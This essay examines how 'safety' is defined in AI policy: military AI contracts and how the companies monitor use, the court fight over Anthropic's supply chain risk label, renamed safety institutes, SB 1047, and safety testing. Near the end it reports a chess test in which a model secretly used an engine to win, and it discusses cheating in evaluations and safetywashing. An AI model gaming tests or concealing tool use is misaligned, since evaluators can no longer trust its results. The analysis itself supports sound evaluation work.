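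The weapons clause bars the Department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". So the clause requires human control of a weapon only if a law, regulation, or policy does. Likewise, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only those that require a human's approval under the same authorities. The contract also cites a 2023 Department directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems before deployment, which implies that some will be deployed.

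For intelligence work, the Department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and with several existing laws and directives, as it already had to. The next sentence rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room to argue that monitoring is allowed if it has some constraint, such as a time limit or a stated purpose. The last sentence bans domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it.

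OpenAI said that the government couldn't loosen the limits by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". Of the rules named in the published language, only the weapons directive has a date that would fix a version. The Department can rewrite the undated "Department policy", though an unpublished clause may deal with this.

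On 2 March OpenAI and the Department added two sentences to their agreement. One bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the other, the Department states that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially bought personal information. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

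The additions are an improvement because they drop the word "unconstrained" and explicitly address purchased data. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make a breach depend on intent. An analyst who tracks a foreign suspect and also picks up the movements of a hundred Americans could say that tracking the Americans wasn't deliberate. The additions also left the weapons clause unchanged.

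### Did OpenAI get more guardrails?

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It said other companies had relied mainly on usage policies, whereas its own agreement relied mainly on technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates its own "safety stack", including classifiers, programs that check how people are using a model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government.

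The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for the Department was purely contractual. The company couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the Department used Claude. The version for government customers recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them and the monitoring couldn't block anything. Anthropic would probably never have known if an officer had broken the policy.

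Amodei disagreed sharply in a memo to staff on 27 February, which *The Information* later published. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the messaging about the deal "straight up lies". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, and he wrote before the March additions. Still, there is a serious objection to relying on the safety layer, because technical controls enforce whatever limits someone sets for them. If OpenAI's classifiers block a lawful use that the contract permits, the Department can complain that it isn't getting what it paid for. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, but the published clauses don't settle whether that discretion would override the uses the contract permits.

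OpenAI also argued that a cloud-only system can't power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. The argument is less convincing for a system that picks targets at a headquarters and sends them over a network to weapons elsewhere. So OpenAI's assurance that its models will never power autonomous weapons depends heavily on how the company uses its discretion.

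Both companies can therefore claim to have the safer contract. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was worded more strictly, and OpenAI had better means of noticing a breach. Counting guardrails doesn't show whether the stricter wording or the better detection matters more, and since the work is classified, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's controls have ever stopped anything.

Caitlin Kalinowski gave up her job at OpenAI over the agreement, which suggests she meant her objection, though her resignation can't show how the clauses would work in practice. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, and said it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

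### A test case: buying Americans' location data

Amodei's example of surveillance that is legal but shouldn't be was the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but an AI system can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life and do this for millions of people. OpenAI wrote that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. The two companies may have had different practices in mind, so it helps to apply their wording to a particular purchase.

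Suppose a military unit buys a year of phone location records covering everyone in an American city and asks a model to work out who attended a protest outside a base and where they live. Amodei's statement plainly rules this out. A government lawyer could defend it under OpenAI's wording of 28 February. The broker sells the records openly, so they arguably aren't "private", and a search about one protest arguably isn't "unconstrained". The contract cites directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose, but the unit could describe its work as protecting the base, which isn't an intelligence activity. After 2 March the search becomes very hard to defend, because it deliberately tracks Americans with purchased data.

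Two variations give different results.

| What the model does with the purchased records | Anthropic's line | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies everyone who attended a protest | Forbidden | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
| Follows one named American for a year | Probably allowed, since this isn't "mass" surveillance | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
| Searches the whole city for people who met a suspected foreign spy | Unclear | Probably allowed | Unclear, since the tracking of bystanders may not be "deliberate" |

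On this subject, OpenAI's amended wording is at least as strict as Anthropic's public position, and stricter when the target is one person. The search for the spy's contacts is a hard case for both companies. Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence, but to find the contacts the model would have to go through the movements of everyone in a city.

The first of the added sentences opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the clause could be read as permitting the purchase of data if that is lawful. That reading would give the reference to purchased data almost no effect, and courts usually avoid reading a contract that way. But a court is unlikely ever to hear the case, because OpenAI would first have to detect the breach, and the remedy it mentions is ending the contract.

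The amendment also makes the gap between Anthropic and the Department look smaller than it did in their public quarrel. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." The Department could evidently accept some limits on surveillance. OpenAI had described those limits as consistent with existing law and as the Department's own understanding of its duties, so the Department could agree to them without conceding that a supplier could overrule it.

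### Why two courts disagreed

The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeals court brief. Challenges under one law go to a federal trial court, and Anthropic filed its case in California. Challenges under the other go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

The law in the California case dates from a defence act passed at the end of 2010. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this description. She reasoned that the law targets hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining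 claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's statements to the press.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She thought the Department's conduct didn't fit its stated fear. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential. Michael was still trying to close a deal after calling the company an unacceptable threat, and by April officials were discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was then negotiating against the company, provided it instead. Lin held that the agencies that carried out Trump's order had also acted unlawfully. The government's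 lawyers didn't defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that it had no basis in the statute.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, he wrote, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

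On the majority's reading, Anthropic's motives for restricting Claude don't matter, so a company that restricts a model for humane reasons can pose the same risk under the law as one that does it out of spite. The wording partly supports this, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". But the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", suggest that Congress had hostile acts in mind. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

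The courts applied different statutes, but they also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One of Claude's refusals occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas treated such refusals as evidence that the restrictions could hinder the government.

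They disagreed in a similar way about whether the Department had punished Anthropic for its speech. Katsas, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that the Department kept giving Anthropic work during its years of campaigning for AI safety, and acted only once the company rejected an essential contract term. Lin observed that the punishment came a day after Amodei criticised the government in public. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and the criticism, so the timing can't show which of them mattered. Michael's memo is better evidence, because its reasons include both Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That makes it hard to accept Katsas's finding that there was no causal connection between the company's speech and the punishment,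 even if the Department might have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide the free speech question. At the hearing in May, she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

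### When a guardrail counts as a security risk

Under the majority's reasoning, a safety measure can be a security threat. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks so that people can't use it to cause harm. To the Department, a refusal is an equipment failure that the supplier built in on purpose. Both descriptions can be true of the same refusal, because the companies and the Department are protecting different things.

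The Department is entitled to worry about this. Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles about avoiding harm and respecting freedom, as well as on fixed prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. A buyer can read the prohibitions but can't easily predict how the principles will lead a model to act in an unfamiliar situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that during the hearing Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

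However, the same is true of every large language model, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more control than Anthropic ever had, since OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and can update the classifiers that check how the Department uses them. Anthropic's lack of access to its deployed models looked like a weakness when OpenAI compared the two contracts, but in California it was Anthropic's best evidence that it couldn't sabotage anything. If built-in restrictions and unpredictability are enough to exclude a supplier, the Department could exclude OpenAI too. It hasn't, presumably because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes". The Department's position is consistent, since a supplier with the same technical power is more worrying if it has already said which lawful orders it won't support, but it depends more on the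 company's attitude than on its software.

The effect may be larger on other suppliers than on Anthropic. Companies that want military contracts now have a reason to leave their red lines out of them, or to include only those already in law. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply chain risk. The government has described the label's reach more narrowly than Hegseth did. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said in the California case that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

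Nobody in either case disputed that the Department could stop buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets it keep Claude out of its contractors' work for it, despite Anthropic's victory in California. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government had also appealed against an earlier injunction that Lin granted in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

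The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

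## How have governments and lobbies changed what the word covers?

In the Pentagon dispute, the US government treated a company's limits on its own model as a security risk. Since 2023, governments have also renamed AI summits, AI institutes and, in the US, the technology itself, often dropping the word "safety".

### The summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later hosts left "safety" out of the name: the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

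The summits' names are a poor guide to what they produced. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, a more definite commitment than anything in the Bletchley declaration. The evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley still appears each year as the *International AI Safety Report*.

The Paris summit brought a change of policy. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the future, though he added that this didn't mean dropping every safety concern. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and warned other countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments. So he rejected the word "safety" but kept much of what others call security. The United States and Britain both refused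 to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain objected partly because it thought the declaration didn't address national security enough.

### Britain changes "Safety" to "Security"

Three days after Vance spoke, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the Institute's work "won't change". That isn't entirely consistent with the release's statement that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

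The original plan is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which listed four things to test:

- whether a model could help people commit crimes or build weapons
- effects on society, including biased output, discrimination, privacy and psychological harm
- how well a model's safeguards work
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

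Bias was therefore part of the plan, so dropping it was a real change. The promise not to focus on freedom of speech changed nothing, because that wasn't on the list. Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. He may have been right about how the staff had spent their time, since the plan doesn't show what work they did. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But that scheme supports new remedies for bias, and doesn't replace a team that can test a company's model before release.

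Most of the other work continued. Kyle wrote in the letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. The first grants under the new name, worth up to £200,000 each, covered human oversight and control as well as misuse, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The work on society didn't stop altogether either. The Institute's researchers helped run a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which *Science* published in December 2025.

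The new name fits the work badly by the government's own definitions. In 2023 it defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers. Testing whether a model helps terrorists make a nerve agent is safety work on those definitions, because the people who need protection are outside the system. The new name would instead suggest a body that mainly protects models from hackers, but Kyle was using "security" to mean national security.

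Certification was never part of the Institute's job under either name. Ministers wrote in 2023 that its goal was not to designate any system "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. A company whose model the Institute has tested can truthfully say that the government examined the model, but not that the government found it safe.

### The American institute loses the word

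The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In its strategic vision of May 2024, the institute set out to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions that work on safety. At the same time, the department announced plans for a global network of such institutes.

In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute's outside researchers and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security.

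Under Lutnick's list of tasks, the new center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control and discrimination aren't among the examples. The word "demonstrable" could exclude even a severe danger if nobody has seen it yet. The center would also assess Chinese and other rival systems for hidden backdoors. Another of its tasks, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, has little to do with measuring risk.

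| Body | Stated work that continued | Dropped or moved | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute, February 2025 | Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Bias | A team on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse images |
| US institute, June 2025 | Voluntary agreements and tests for weapons and cyberattacks | The general aim of advancing AI safety | Assessing rivals' systems and opposing foreign regulation |

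Observers disagree about what the American change meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, called it a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission". The list of tasks supports Carvao's reading. MacKenzie's is supported by the continued testing, which the center extended in May 2026 to unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

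The word "safety" came from the journalists. A month later, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its title pairs innovation with security, and its opening criticizes "overly burdensome regulation".

By the autumn of 2026 the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials there, who are supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some results still reach the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI published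 DualChem, a test of how risky models are in chemistry, which came out of a partnership with the center. But a published test is no substitute for the government's findings about particular models. For an outsider checking a company's claim, whether the center publishes those findings matters more than whether its name includes "safety".

### What is "Super Intelligence"?

The center's third name followed from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect well beyond the best human minds. The order instead gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people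 set.

Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording until someone amends them. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

Government bodies have been inconsistent in adopting Trump's rebrand of AI as "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", but half of them were for projects with "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who keep the old term "the enemy".

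This looks like the metalinguistic negotiation that Plunkett and Sundell describe, except that one side is imposing its usage by order. The change matters for safety because people were already using "superintelligence" to name a danger. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that humanity could hardly keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. As the order uses the word, Sanders's ban would cover spam filters, and Wang would need a new word for the systems he warned about. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, has said that Congress will reserve "SI" for models that come close to the older, stricter meaning. So far the confusion seems to be mostly a nuisance, but a new statutory definition could change which systems a law covers.

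### One Chinese word for safety and security

In everyday Chinese, one word, *anquan*, covers both "safety" and "security". Speakers narrow it by adding another word, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). Translators into English have to choose between the two meanings. *Anquan* becomes "safety" in the official English title of China's main guidance on AI risks, the "AI Safety Governance Framework", and "security" in the name of the national standards committee on "Cybersecurity" that produced it.

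Chinese speakers can still tell an accident from an attack, but an English reader may mistake the translator's choice of "safety" or "security" for the Chinese government's. A set of 2024 requirements for chatbots circulates in English as both "basic safety requirements" and "basic security requirements", and the first risk it lists is content that violates "core socialist values". An American who hears that China takes AI safety seriously may think of engineered pathogens. Chinese officials use the term for such dangers, but also for political speech that an American would expect the law to protect.

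"Human control" is easier to translate, and officials in Britain and China now use it. The 2025 edition of the Chinese framework warned that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", as Singhal notes. According to the Chinese account of Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI.

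The phrase names a specific fear, which is why such different governments can share it. But it doesn't cover what people do with AI that is fully under their control, such as a police force tracking dissidents or a criminal planning a poisoning. Two governments can agree to the words without agreeing on which humans should be in control or what they may do.

### Both sides of SB 1047 argued for safety

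California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". Those included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce these rules.

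The sponsors argued that the leading companies had already promised, at Seoul and elsewhere, to do most of what the bill required, but nobody could make them keep those promises. The bill would give a company a reason not to skip a test to beat a rival, while companies that meant their promises would lose little.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the dangers of frontier models, including those to national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision of the bill. Kwon's argument was mainly about which level of government should regulate, and it would have been stronger if Congress had been about to act. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had resigned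 from OpenAI over safety, wrote publicly that the company's opposition disappointed but didn't surprise them.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and be held liable if a catastrophe followed, rather than have officials enforce detailed plans before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of these changes, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. The changes made the bill less prescriptive but also less useful for checking safety claims early, because the main test of whether a company had taken enough care would come after a disaster or when one was imminent.

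Some of the strongest objections came from people who publish or use open models. A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them or stop others from removing the guardrails. Critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers facing liability would stop releasing models, and that academic research would suffer. Their objection is partly about safety, because outsiders can inspect an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. But removing guardrails costs much less than that, so the original developer could still have been liable. The sponsors could answer that a free model can cause as serious a catastrophe as a paid one.

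Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning team, wanted legislators to regulate the uses of AI models and leave the models and their developers alone. He compared a model to an electric motor, which may end up in a blender or a guided bomb, and concluded that safety is a property of the application. Khlaaf starts from much the same premise but wants developers to do more to justify their safety claims. That premise is weakest for the harms that SB 1047 listed, because nobody can regulate a terrorist's use of a model after the weights are public.

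Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

The factual part of Newsom's argument is sound, since training cost is only a rough proxy for danger. But that is a reason to cover more models, and his veto left California covering none. A false sense of security does harm only if people relax because of it, and Newsom offered no evidence that they would. He also warned that the bill could hinder innovation, a separate objection about how much innovation the state should give up to reduce a risk. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that also relies on a computing threshold, so he can't have found the threshold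 alone unacceptable.

### Safety in campaign advertising

After SB 1047, the industry put money into elections as well as lobbying. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own committees to back state candidates, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that it was putting $65 million into them. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. At that point, far more of the known money backed lighter regulation.

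The two sides gave many of the same reasons. Leading the Future argued that badly designed rules would help China overtake the United States. Public First Action also wants the United States to stay ahead, and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad. Both treat Chinese leadership in AI as a danger, but they disagree about whether American regulation makes it more likely. Neither side's advertising did much to answer that factual question.

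Khlaaf and Myers West reject the assumption behind both. They argue that the race is being used to justify lower safety thresholds, which may themselves weaken the United States because an adversary could exploit flawed models once they are inside military systems and infrastructure. They are right that speed isn't the same as security. Still, an unreliable American system is just as much of a problem whether or not China has a better one, so a country could sensibly worry about both unreliable systems and falling behind.

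Companies and advocacy groups have also both invoked child safety. One of Meta's committees campaigned for putting parents in charge of how children use apps and AI, which sounds protective but places the duty on parents rather than Meta. In California, the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and chatbots, and OpenAI filed a rival one. The two merged their proposals in January 2026. Since any campaign can claim to protect children, anyone judging such a measure has to check what it requires and of whom.

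Donors who wanted to influence AI policy sometimes paid for advertisements that avoided the subject. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI. The group's advertisements attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities.

### Are the frameworks about security?

The laws that survived these fights, such as SB 53, largely require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In November 2026 Singhal argued that both the frameworks and these laws provide security and call it safety. The argument makes three comparisons:

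1. *Who sets the standard.* Society does for safety, and the system's owner does for security. The developers write their own thresholds.
2. *What it covers.* Safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it. The frameworks concentrate on the model and the barriers around it.
3. *When the work is finished.* Safety work can stop, for a time, once the remaining risk is tolerable. Security against an opponent who keeps adapting has no such resting point, so the owner decides what is enough.

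Singhal illustrates this with a gun locked in a box that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but whether people are safe from it depends on the owner and on the laws, training and customs that govern people with guns. Similarly, a model can stay within every limit its developer set while a hospital uses it in a way that kills patients. When people say a model has "gone rogue", they mean it broke a limit somebody set, and Singhal thinks this directs attention away from whoever set it. The "conscience fallacy" in the paper's title is the belief that a system is safe because its developers trained the model to have good judgement.

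Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already cover deployment and the risk that remains after safeguards, so starting from a model's capabilities is reasonable. Singhal accepts that starting point and agrees that safeguards on the model are necessary, but complains that the developer still decides whether those safeguards are sufficient.

A better reply is that the classification depends on which definition of security is used. Singhal says the three comparisons are consistent with the usual distinction between accidents and attacks, but they aren't in the case of greatest concern in the frameworks, where a model deceives its developers because training gave it the wrong goals. No hostile person is involved in that case, and Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety. Under the British government's 2023 definition, nearly everything in the frameworks would also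 count as safety work. A barrier around the model can help the whole system a great deal, because it restrains every user at once, including those no hospital or employer supervises.

Singhal says the claim concerns definition, not effectiveness, so Chalmers's test applies to it directly. If the companies renamed their documents "frontier security frameworks", the first comparison would still have force, because the developers would still be choosing how much risk everyone else has to accept. SB 53 makes them publish that choice but leaves it with them. If a legislature or regulator set the limit instead, the public would have what Singhal is asking for, whichever title the documents had.

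## Can "safe" be defined by a test?

A legislature that set a limit on the risk from AI would also need a way to tell whether a model meets it. The simplest way would be to define "safe" by a test. A model would count as safe if it failed fewer than, say, one trial in a thousand. This is an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure people use to apply it. It would end many arguments, because anyone could run the test, but a model might pass and still hurt people.

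### Meaning and measurement

The physicist Percy Bridgman took operational definitions further than almost anyone. In his laboratory he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, at which every known gauge broke down. He had to invent new ways to measure pressure and ask what his figures meant. In 1927 he wrote that we mean by any concept "nothing more than a set of operations", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

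Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman thought these were strictly two concepts and should have two names. Using one name is convenient as long as both methods give the same answer wherever both work. But nobody should assume that a word keeps its meaning where no one can measure what it describes. Similarly, if a chatbot passes a test of refusing to help with weapons and its developer then connects it to a company's servers, that test no longer supports calling it safe.

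The standard objection to Bridgman is that a concept covers more than any one measurement of it. If "safe" meant only "passes this test", nobody could sensibly ask whether the test was a good one, because it would be right by definition. People do ask that, so they must mean something more by "safe". Under that definition, a company could also make a dangerous model safe by switching to an easier test.

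Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far. Some psychologists who took up his ideas used them more modestly. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, measured hunger by the time since an animal's last meal, but he didn't claim that hunger was nothing else. A researcher who uses an operational definition this way is stating what evidence they will accept for now. "Safe" could have several such definitions, one for each hazard, and people could replace any that proved misleading.

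### Does the test fit its name?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the thing it is named after. Tolman's measure of hunger, the time since a rat last ate, has construct validity for healthy rats but not for a sick rat that hasn't eaten all day and doesn't want to. People judge construct validity by comparing the test's results with everything else they know about the concept.

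A small chess experiment shows how a safety test can go wrong. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play a strong chess program. The instructions said that the test was of "your ability to play chess". Astra had access to a chess engine and used it in all 20 games without disclosing this, winning 19 and drawing one. Developers train these models to use tools, and "your ability" could include the tools within reach, so what looks like cheating may not have been. When Hoang changed the phrase to "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in only one of ten games and lost the other nine.

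So the original test may have measured how Astra interprets a vague phrase rather than whether it will break a rule it understands. Hoang picked the new wording after trying 41 versions, which would normally inflate the result, but the ten games were a fresh run. A reader of the post objected that an AI needing exactly the right wording is dangerous anyway, since users won't know beforehand which wording works. That is true and may be the bigger worry for users, but sensitivity to wording is a different fault from breaking a rule the AI understands, and it needs a different remedy.

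Testers also define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the evaluation or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. NIST has a category called solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. An agent that finds the answers online when nobody has forbidden it to look would fall under NIST's category, but might not be cheating under UK AISI's definition. Bridgman would have said that the two institutes are measuring different things, and anyone comparing their figures should assume so until the results agree.

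### "Safetywashing"

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many of the tests researchers then used to measure AI safety mainly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice they called "safetywashing".

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They applied principal component analysis to the models' results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, to find the single scale that best accounted for the differences between models. That scale captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and 0% means no relation. They treated anything under 40%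 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

Two tests of alignment with human preferences did badly:

| Test | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | A language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote between the answers of two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

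MT-Bench therefore correlated more strongly with the capability scale than two capability tests typically did with each other. A company that spent more on training could expect a better "alignment" score without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues recommended that people who design safety tests publish the tests' correlation with capability, and proposed defining AI safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

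Their recommendation is sensible, but their definition would leave out too much. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes in prescriptions, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. A high correlation with capability shows that the company deserves no separate credit for safety, but the model may still be less dangerous. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero.

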